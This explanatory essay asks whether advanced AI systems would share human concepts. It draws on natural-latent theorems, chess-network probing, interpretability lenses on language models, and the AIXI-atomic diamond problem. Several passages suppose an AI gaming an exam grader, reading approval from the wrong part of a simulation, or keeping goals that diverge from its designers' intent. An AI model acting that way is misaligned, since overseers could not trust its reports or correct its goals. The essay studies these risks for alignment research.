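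Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation determines the same quantity and the two are independent given that quantity. The world could therefore contain many regularities that are useful for prediction but don't guarantee that different minds will share a concept.

### What the theorem proves

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variables must account for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so both sets meet the mediation condition. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

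The "if" part holds because Bob's variables account for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal Alice's variable, that information is part of what they share, so Bob's variables must also determine hers.

For the "only if" part, note that Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable. Once we know *X*₁, it gives no further information about *X*₂, and the same holds with the two swapped. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases, then each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

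The result still holds approximately when the conditions do. If Bob's variables miss the mediation condition by ε<sub>med</sub> bits and Alice's misses the redundancy condition by ε<sub>red</sub> bits, then

*H*(Λ<sub>Alice</sub> | Λ<sub>Bob</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so ε<sub>med</sub> is zero. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

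Bob could be an AI that simulates every molecule of a gas. A complete microstate meets the mediation condition, so the temperature must be a function of it. The theorem therefore applies to replacement as well as divergence. An AI that dropped the concept of temperature would still have all the information needed to recover it.

But "is a function of" is much weaker than "is interpretable". The theorem limits the remaining uncertainty, but not the work needed to calculate one variable from the other. If someone encrypts the neighbour's diary with a fixed key, the encrypted text determines every word of the diary, yet nobody without the key can read it. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that familiar concepts may correspond to very complicated functions of a network's internals.

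Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a proven result, that a system that can pass only limited information between its parts should tend to represent a natural latent directly, because the latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition. This also depends on the system's capacity being limited in the right place, which raises the difficulties with premise 4 again.

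The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but even this can be hard to satisfy. A much more capable AI would presumably predict the neighbour's behaviour better than people do, so its probabilities would differ from theirs. The theorem then would not directly apply to the AI's concepts for that behaviour. It applies best to things people already predict about as well as anyone could, such as whether a light is on.

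### Yudkowsky's disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky denies premise 5 in item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He writes that the AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He adds that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is thinking, and that the thinking behind its numbers would probably not translate well into terms a person could understand.

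In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI risk is whether the efficient concepts are the ones people use. He gives "maybe about 10-20%" to the possibility that Yudkowsky is basically right, and thinks a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable if so. In that case, a faithful translation of a human concept might be extremely long in the AI's internal language, or might not fit in the system at all. The AI could not then represent what people mean by an instruction, and tools for reading its internals would give only rough indications that fail in new situations.

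Yudkowsky's reply in 2024 was narrower than item 33. He accepted that an AI might have distinct thoughts about electrons, but explained why he expects other concepts to diverge from human ones. He argued that concepts about what one can do with things depend on the system's abilities. He expects reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ even more. His example is the concept "easy to understand". An AI might have no general idea of effort and instead sort problems by how they respond to seven different kinds of method. He counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

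The distinction is useful but hard to draw. One commenter listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that aren't reflective. Another objected to "marriage", because after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that two people had never been married, while others would say they had. Many concepts that describe the neighbour's life are mixed in this way. Whether she is at home is mostly a fact about the world, but whether she is a good friend depends partly on who is judging.

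Another commenter argued that a system has to model human values to predict people efficiently, because people act on their values. A teacher can better predict the mistakes students will make on a math problem if she knows the right answer. Similarly, an AI would better predict what people say about their values if it had a clear idea of what they are trying to express.

This is a good reply when the AI is predicting people. It could represent "easy to understand" as a fact about the neighbour, just as a doctor can know what a patient finds painful without feeling the pain. But that doesn't mean the AI would use the same concept when choosing its own actions. An inspector might be able to tell what the AI expects the neighbour to do, but not what the AI itself plans to do.

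Yudkowsky also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether present training methods can reliably give an AI any particular goal, even one it can represent. Wentworth doubts that they differ much on this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do so either. Shared concepts would therefore make it easier to state a goal for an AI, but would not ensure that the AI adopted it.

### Different senses and different resources

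The most general objection to premise 5 is that how efficient a concept is depends on the senses, goals, memory and hardware of the mind using it. An AI could work at the same level as people, and the concepts most efficient for it could still be different from theirs.

Which colour concepts are most efficient can depend on a system's senses. Human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. A camera that measures 30 wavelength bands can easily distinguish them. For a system with such a camera, the human category "yellow" would discard information that might help it detect a diseased plant, so different categories could be more efficient.

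Even the physics of gases contains a case like this. Suppose a box at 300 kelvin has a wall down the middle, with half a mole of neon-20 on one side and half a mole of neon-22, a slightly heavier isotope, on the other, at the same pressure. For someone who can't tell the isotopes apart, removing the wall changes nothing. Someone with a membrane that lets only one isotope through could have used the mixing to do up to *RT* ln 2, or 8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 1,730 joules of work. Entropy measures, among other things, how much ability to do work has been lost, so the two observers disagree about how much it rises. Both are right about what they can do with the gas. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the same point with two imaginary kinds of argon.

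People also favour concepts with few parts because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A system without that limit could use a concept that depends on 200 quantities, such as a pattern of activity across the neighbour's whole street. If that concept predicts well and takes little computation, the system has no reason to break it into simpler concepts that a person could keep in mind.

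Physicists also need different concepts at different scales, and these don't always fit together. The bright, wavering lines on the floor of a swimming pool are places where many light rays come together. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness there, while the wave theory predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes. Physicists developed special concepts to describe the region where the two theories meet. Most people never need these concepts, but an AI that worked at many unfamiliar scales might need many like them.

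These examples show that the world alone doesn't determine the best concepts, but they count less against the weaker form of the hypothesis. New senses often leave the old concepts in place and add ones that others can learn. A physicist who acquires the membrane learns to distinguish the isotopes but still uses temperature and pressure. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they quickly recognise it as a distinct kind of thing when they encounter it.

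Temperature can be a natural latent even if it has no single physical basis, so another common objection, that it lacks one, is also weaker than it seems. In a thin gas, temperature reflects the average energy of motion of the molecules, while the radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature but no molecules. A natural latent requires only that the same quantity can be determined from separate parts of the system, and that those parts are nearly independent once that quantity is known. This can be true of both the gas and the radiation.

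The objection is strongest for concepts that are too big for people to hold in memory. A teacher can explain the isotopes of neon in a few minutes, but no explanation lets a person keep track of 200 quantities at once.

### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good test because it never saw a human game, so it can't have copied human concepts from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in its network by training linear probes. Each probe estimates some quantity, such as whether a player is in check, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network.

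The researchers took concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human chess knowledge written into it as formulas, and added 116 of their own. They trained separate probes for every layer of the network at many stages of its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Many human concepts were at least partly readable. Most were hard to read until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, after which the probes quickly became more accurate. The same probes did badly on the untrained network, so the concepts came from training.

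On Olah's curve, very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat better ones are confusing because they can't yet express the right concepts. Models then become clearer as they improve up to human level, after which they may start to use alien concepts.

Two AlphaZero concepts behaved rather like the last part of this curve. As the program grew stronger, the probes for Stockfish's measure of threats first became more accurate and then less so. Stockfish's measure of piece value also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues note that a probe shows only a correlation, and Stockfish's formulas are rough versions of the human concepts. AlphaZero may have moved away from a formula because it had learned something better, as a strong human player might.

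The errors of another probe support this explanation. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe read a score from the network that favoured White more than Stockfish's did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula did not account for the capture, while the network had apparently looked ahead. Any chess player would understand why the network favoured White more, although the mismatch alone might have made its evaluation seem alien.

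Results from a different chess network are less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They looked for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In early layers, probes could tell with up to 85 per cent accuracy whether a position illustrated a concept. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

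Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are no use. The accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 84 to 72 per cent for knight outposts and from 77 to 73 per cent for control of the centre. They conclude that the network's representations become more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

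That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The last layers of a network have to produce a move, and they can drop a concept once earlier layers have used it. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts stayed readable through AlphaZero's later layers, so this loss doesn't happen in all strong chess programs. The Chess960 results are better evidence of a problem, because they suggest that the network ties its concepts partly to familiar positions.

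### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Finding human concepts in AlphaZero doesn't show how many other concepts it has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They fed 17,184 positions from each set into the network and counted the independent directions of internal activity they produced. In one important layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent. In the layer that chooses moves, the difference was about 3 per cent. The count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it helped the researchers decide where to look.

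They then treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that helps to explain a plan. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a list of weights **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and **z**⁻ is its activity along a worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is the other way round.

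The researchers filtered the directions they found, because many were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and use it in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter kept only those that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

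Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No grandmaster received a name or explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes Black into moving a pawn beside the king, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. This takes longer, but it weakens Black's pawns, which later lets White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead.

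Each part of this plan, such as provoking a weakness or making a sacrifice, is a standard chess idea with an ordinary name. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which positions it applies each concept to, because it never learned the habits that discourage people from making the same choices. One grandmaster described a related idea as useful but "not natural". The gravitational-wave detectors also combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

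This is weak evidence that people can learn whatever concepts a stronger AI uses. Four people took part, there was no comparison group, and a correct answer meant agreeing with AlphaZero. The grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Above all, the researchers selected concepts that another player could learn, so the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. If world champions need this much help with a board game, an ordinary inspector might struggle with an AI's concepts in a less familiar field.

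### Do AI systems converge with one another?

If natural abstractions exist, AI systems with different designs should also come to resemble one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They compared language models with image models by checking whether both treat the same items as similar. For example, if an image model places a photograph of a harbour close to one of a beach, a language model that matches it would place the two captions close together.

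Better language models more closely matched image models in which items they placed closest together, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean a complete match. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether this was a strong match obscured by noise or a large remaining difference. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome. They also point out that young children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless the children had already identified most of the likely meanings.

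Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the internal codes of some text models into those of others without any matched examples. This would hardly be possible unless the codes had a similar overall geometry. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some standard measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure between image and language models disappeared. The models were still similar to a significant degree in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

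Agreement about which things belong together is the more important finding for the argument about the neighbour, because a concept such as "door" groups similar things. But agreement between two AI systems doesn't make either of them interpretable, because they could share a concept that no person has.

### Words inside a language model

The most direct recent evidence about interpretability comes from Anthropic's Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds a pattern of internal activity for each item in a model's vocabulary. The pattern is the one that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

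*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>]

where *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the network's activity at that layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> is its activity at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final activity at the same point in the text or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts keeps the effects that a pattern has in general and removes those peculiar to one text.

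According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns affect the model's answers. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model therefore uses the same internal concept for several purposes, much as a person does.

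This is strong evidence that a current AI reasons partly with human concepts. But the lens can find only patterns linked to single vocabulary items, so every concept it finds already has a human label. If the model had a concept with no single word for it, the lens might show several loosely related words or nothing at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, most of what the lens shows is unreadable.

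The word-linked patterns also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, with only a few dozen concepts active at a time. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. It evidently had a second way of using the fact that the passage was Spanish, which the replacement did not alter.

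An inspector could therefore learn a lot about how such a model reasons through a forecast of the neighbour's evening, but could miss a forecast that it makes automatically. The results also bear on Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts, because some active patterns seem to describe the model's own work, such as "halfway" and "done" while it counts to five. But the lens returns only words, so it can't show whether the model's concept of being halfway through a task matches a person's.

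### The role of human data

Language models might share human concepts simply because they learn from human writing. People write about the world in terms of neighbours, doors and dentist appointments. A network that predicts their sentences has to learn these categories, even if a mind that learned about the world another way would never form them.

The same explanation covers much of the agreement between image and language models. People choose what to photograph, frame the picture and write the caption, using cameras designed to record the light that human eyes can see. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the range of data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose what to point them at. Two systems trained on such data can converge because human choices shaped what both of them learned from.

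This can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, yet it developed many concepts that chess players recognise. But chess is a very small world, with rules that people wrote and a goal that AlphaZero shared with human players. In the orbit experiments, which also used no human text, networks learned a recognisable ellipse or force depending on how much of the past they could take as input. So the structure of a problem can lead a network to a human concept, but which concept it finds may depend on details of its design.

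Nobody has yet tested the two explanations against each other for everyday concepts such as "person". That would take a capable system that learned about people without human language, human images or human choices about what to record, and no such system exists. The uncertainty matters less for AI systems trained largely on human data, because both explanations predict that these systems will have a recognisable concept of a neighbour. If a future system learned mainly from its own trials, as AlphaZero did, or from sensors that people lack, its data would not supply the human categories, and premise 5 would depend on the natural abstraction hypothesis alone.

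## What would follow if computation were unlimited

If computation were unlimited, a system would not need to compress information, and it might predict the neighbour's evening from physics alone. Physical limits rule out such a predictor for the whole world, but imagining one helps show which parts of the argument depend on computation being limited.

### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a predictor of this kind in his essay *True Believers* (1981). In his view, a creature has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it acts sensibly on them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that highly intelligent Martians might not need this assumption. People would seem as simple to them as thermostats seem to engineers, and they could predict everything a person does from the motions of particles. People might then count as having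 beliefs only to less capable observers.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have moved his fingers differently or spoken in a different voice, or another broker could have placed the same order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who didn't notice what these cases have in common would have missed a pattern in the world.

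He also imagined a prediction contest between a person and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The person overhears her and predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every physical interaction on the way, including how the car slows down at each junction. If the Martian knew nothing of beliefs and plans, the person's success would look like magic to it.

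In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He used a grid of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with some dots flipped at random. A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent are flipped, we can describe the stripes in a few bits and list the exceptions in about 73 more. At 25 per cent the exceptions take about 730 bits, and at 50 per cent describing the stripes saves nothing. The saving depends on the dots and not on the observer, so the stripes remain real even for an observer with unlimited memory.

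The strongest reply to Dennett is that the Martians can predict just as well without the patterns he describes. They could even simulate the broker placing the same order with different finger movements and find that the market reacts in the same way. They would miss only that these cases are alike, and noticing it would not improve their forecasts. This reply works against the argument that an AI with unlimited computing power would think in terms of people, because that argument requires the AI to use the patterns, and Dennett shows only that they exist.

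But the reply is incomplete, because people ask for predictions in high-level terms. Someone with a list of where every particle will be at six o'clock can't tell whether the neighbour will be home without knowing which particles make up her and her house. In the terms of State Space Compression, unlimited computation removes the need for the compression map, but the prediction map is still needed to turn a predicted state into the quantity someone asked about. Dennett's Martian likewise can't match the person's prediction in the contest without knowing which arrangements of particles count as a car and a bottle. Even with unlimited computation, a system has to recognise people whenever its task refers to them, although it no longer has to reason in terms of them.

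### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In 2024 a reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked John Wentworth why human concepts might not translate into an AI's ontology, given that language models can already talk about people. Wentworth gave the toy example of an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields, from which modern physics derives all particles. Its world model contains people in that it simulates everything they consist of, but none of its reasoning uses the concept of a person. Someone giving it an instruction would have to specify exactly what the instruction means in terms of quantum fields.

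Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to work this way. He meant the case to show that a system could be highly capable, and deal successfully with people, without using their concepts.

The reader assumed that the AI would have to switch to human concepts to hold a conversation or pass a physics exam, much as a physicist ignores relativity when solving a simple mechanics problem. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, argued that the AI could instead simulate the result of each possible sequence of sounds from its speaker, then play the one that would achieve its goal. In an exam, it could predict which marks on the paper would cause the grader to award points. He noted that exam coaches already tell students to guess which answer the graders will accept rather than take a question literally.

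This answer depends entirely on unlimited computation. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible 100-character replies using only 26 letters and a space, and the AI would have to simulate the grader's reaction to each. A system with limited computation would have to discard nearly all of them without simulating them, and the obvious way to do that is to work out what the question means.

The reader then asked whether such a capable system could find a way to understand human concepts. Wentworth thought it perhaps could but would have no reason to. Any goal or training signal is ultimately some physical event, and the quantum simulator is better than human concepts at predicting which actions lead to that event. If computation is unlimited, even a tiny gain in accuracy is reason enough to prefer the simulator.

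A limited AI has another reason to learn human concepts: it needs them to understand what people have written. One commenter argued that an AI unable to understand what people want would also be unable to understand their science books, and would have to rediscover everything in them by slow experiment. The quantum-field AI does not need the books because it already has the physics, but an AI that starts with less has much to gain from reading them.

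### Getting words out of a simulation

Another participant in the discussion argued that the quantum-field AI would still have to learn to read words out of its simulations. Suppose its developers train it to predict the next word in a philosopher's books. A perfect simulation of the philosopher would contain that word, but only as part of an enormous collection of field values, so training would have to produce some method of extracting it. After a great deal of practice at this, the AI could presumably simulate someone asking the philosopher a new moral question and read out the answer.

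This suggestion also weakens one of the worries in Wentworth's post, that a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI. A system with room for a quantum-level simulation of a person should also have room for the translation. But it might still lack a way to tell the correct translation from others that fit the training data equally well.

The main objection to the suggestion was that training checks whether the word is correct, but not which part of the simulated world the AI read it from. The AI might have found it in the philosopher's brain, in the sound waves in his room, or in the memory chips of a computer that stores the book. All three give the right word for every book in the training data. They stop matching once the philosopher has left the room or someone has reused the memory, and the AI might then treat meaningless field values as his opinions.

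Engineers usually look for such errors by testing a system on examples they kept out of training. This would not reveal the errors here if those examples came from the same sources, because the computer's memory would also contain the right words for them.

The participant who had made the suggestion replied that the AI's near-omniscience caused the problem and that alien concepts had little to do with it. This is largely right. An AI with ordinary concepts could make a similar mistake if it learned to predict what a database would record about the neighbour instead of what she would do, while a quantum-field AI would avoid the mistake if it read from the right part of its simulation. The memory-chip error also requires knowledge that a limited system would almost never have, since the text of a book contains almost no information about the computer that stores it.

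### Approval when nobody is there

Wentworth and the first reader discussed a request to improve a company in a way that its owners would accept after long deliberation. The reader expected the AI to understand the words. In any doubtful case, it could predict how a person would answer if asked whether this still counted as "the company". Wentworth replied that the AI would judge its success by its own understanding of the request, which might differ greatly from the owners' in unfamiliar situations.

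While an owner is there to give a verdict, the AI is predicting an actual event, which can prove it wrong. A later comment argued that this changes when nobody is present, because "what a human would approve" then refers to something that never happens, and the AI has to fill in the details from its own model. An AI that matched people's verdicts in training by tracking some pattern in the fields might keep following that pattern even when the pattern no longer had anything to do with approval.

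With unlimited computing power, the AI could add an owner to its simulation and see what she says. But it would still have to decide what to tell her, how to word the question and how long to let her think. She might approve a plan to dismiss half the staff after reading a one-page summary, but reject it after a week of talking to the people affected. Even if the AI predicted both verdicts perfectly, it could not tell from these predictions which verdict should count. People choose between such procedures using concepts like "well informed" and "under pressure", which the quantum-field AI doesn't use.

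A comment in the same discussion, among the replies to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, made a stronger claim by comparing people with a thermostat, as Nozick had done. We can interpret a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three. People's behaviour is ambiguous too. Someone who drives to work every day risks her life, either because she underestimates the danger or because she cares about things besides survival. A perfect simulation of the drive is compatible with both explanations.

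An opponent of this view replied that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that some situations would clearly satisfy and others clearly would not. Facts about their evolution and their brains could also help to identify those goals. The reply seems right about many ordinary cases. If the driver switches to the train after seeing the accident statistics, she had probably misjudged the danger. But to learn this from a simulation, the AI has to know to look for mistakes and corrections.

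These difficulties would remain even with unlimited computation, and an AI that thinks in terms of people would face them too. But it would have an easier starting point. Its model would already contain people and opinions, so it would need to fill in only a few details to define "her opinion after a week of thought", while an AI that modeled only quantum fields would have to define every word of that phrase.

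### A goal about diamonds

The diamond problem raises the same issue without involving human opinions. Arbital defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An AI's designers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or where to find it in the AI's world model, even though this goal seems as clear as any they could give it.

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computer program that might be producing the data from its sensors, and gives more weight to simple programs that fit the data. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers can interpret a program's forecast of the webcam's data, because the forecast has the same format as the data. But they have no general method for identifying what represents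 diamonds in the program, even if it contains a perfect model of every atom. Rewarding AIXI for images of diamonds would not help, since it could put a picture of diamonds in front of the webcam.

AIXI-atomic is a variant that tries to solve this problem by restricting the programs to ones its designers can interpret. Suppose they know about atoms but have never heard of atomic nuclei. Their agent works as follows:

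1. It considers only universes that consist of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, which for carbon is 6, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to.
2. For each universe, it calculates what its webcam would record.
3. It raises the probability of universes that match the webcam's actual data and lowers the probability of the rest.
4. For each possible action, it counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms in each universe, and averages the counts according to the universes' probabilities.
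5. It takes the action with the highest average.

In a world of classical atoms, this agent would make diamonds. In the real world, experiments eventually show that atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A sensible person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom consists of electrons and a nucleus with six protons and some neutrons, and would carry on as before. AIXI-atomic can't do this because none of the universes it considers contains a nucleus.

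The simplest universe that still fits AIXI-atomic's data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but we have no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

Like Dennett's Martians, the AI can keep making excellent predictions throughout, in its case for the webcam, so testing their accuracy would not reveal that the AI's goal no longer refers to anything around it.

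Arbital points out that an agent that believed in quarks could behave identically if it placed no value on diamonds made from them. Suppose such an agent thinks there is one chance in a billion that it lives in the universe with the imaginary computer. It can either turn a mountain into ordinary diamond or take an action that would make a single gram of diamond outside the computer, if that universe exists. The agent places no value on ordinary diamond, so it chooses the second action for an expected gain of a billionth of a gram.

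### What remains when computation is limited

A limited AI would use a multi-level map of the world rather than search through whole universes of atoms. In that map, "diamond" and "carbon" would remain useful concepts even after the AI changed its model of the underlying physics. It is therefore unlikely to fail the way AIXI-atomic does, but it still has to keep its goal attached to a concept whose meaning it is revising. Arbital called this the utility rebinding problem and reported that nobody had yet proposed a formula that would solve it in the way common sense suggests.

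People have had to solve a similar problem. Arbital suggests that someone who despairs on learning that everyone is made of atoms has a version of it, because human desires attach to the brain's built-in representation of people, and thinking of people as atoms doesn't trigger those desires. Most people who learn physics keep their old concept of a person, add the physics to it, and continue to care about their neighbours.

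One critic, in a comment on Arbital's page, thought the difficulty arose mainly because the imaginary designers wrote the definition of diamond by hand. An AI that had learned from experience what "carbon" refers to could use the same learning process when its physics changed, and its beliefs about carbon would adjust along with the rest. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, recalled that Yudkowsky too had once been fairly optimistic. He had expected progress in AI to solve the problem along the way, because carbon in diamond is a stable concept, but the commenter wasn't sure whether he still thought so.

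The critic's point is a good one for ordinary diamonds, but it doesn't cover cases that the old concept never had to distinguish. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds, so an agent that had never heard of neutrons would have had no reason to decide whether it counted as carbon. Once the agent knows about neutrons, the decision matters because carbon-14 is radioactive. In a diamond made entirely of it, half the atoms would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. With more computation, the agent could predict the decay more precisely, but that wouldn't show whether the original goal included carbon-14.

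If an AI redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will also determine whether a chimpanzee is a person, perhaps without anyone having considered the question. A chimpanzee has many of the relevant brain regions and abilities, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no human-like language. A working computer copy of a human brain would raise a similar question.

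An AI might use a human concept to predict people but not to choose its own actions, as with "easy to understand". Wentworth accepted this about a year and a half later, when he returned to the discussion. So an AI could know exactly what its designers would say about carbon-14 and still have a goal that doesn't depend on what they would say.

Designers could build an AI that asks them about doubtful cases. Arbital warns that the AI's concept of its designers might also need revising. In an extreme case, its goal might define them as made of carbon atoms while its world model contained only quantum fields. This is much less of a problem for an AI that still has a recognisable concept of a person, since it should be able to identify its designers in most ordinary situations. The AI also has to notice that a case is doubtful before it can ask.

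Limited computation can even cause the problem. According to Arbital, an AI will probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. For example, it might stop keeping track of chemical bonds and identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, as some jewellers' testers do. Those testers can mistake moissanite for diamond. Moissanite is a crystal of silicon and carbon in which every carbon atom is bonded to four silicon atoms, so it contains no diamond by the original definition. An AI that relied on heat conduction while trying to make diamond might make moissanite instead.
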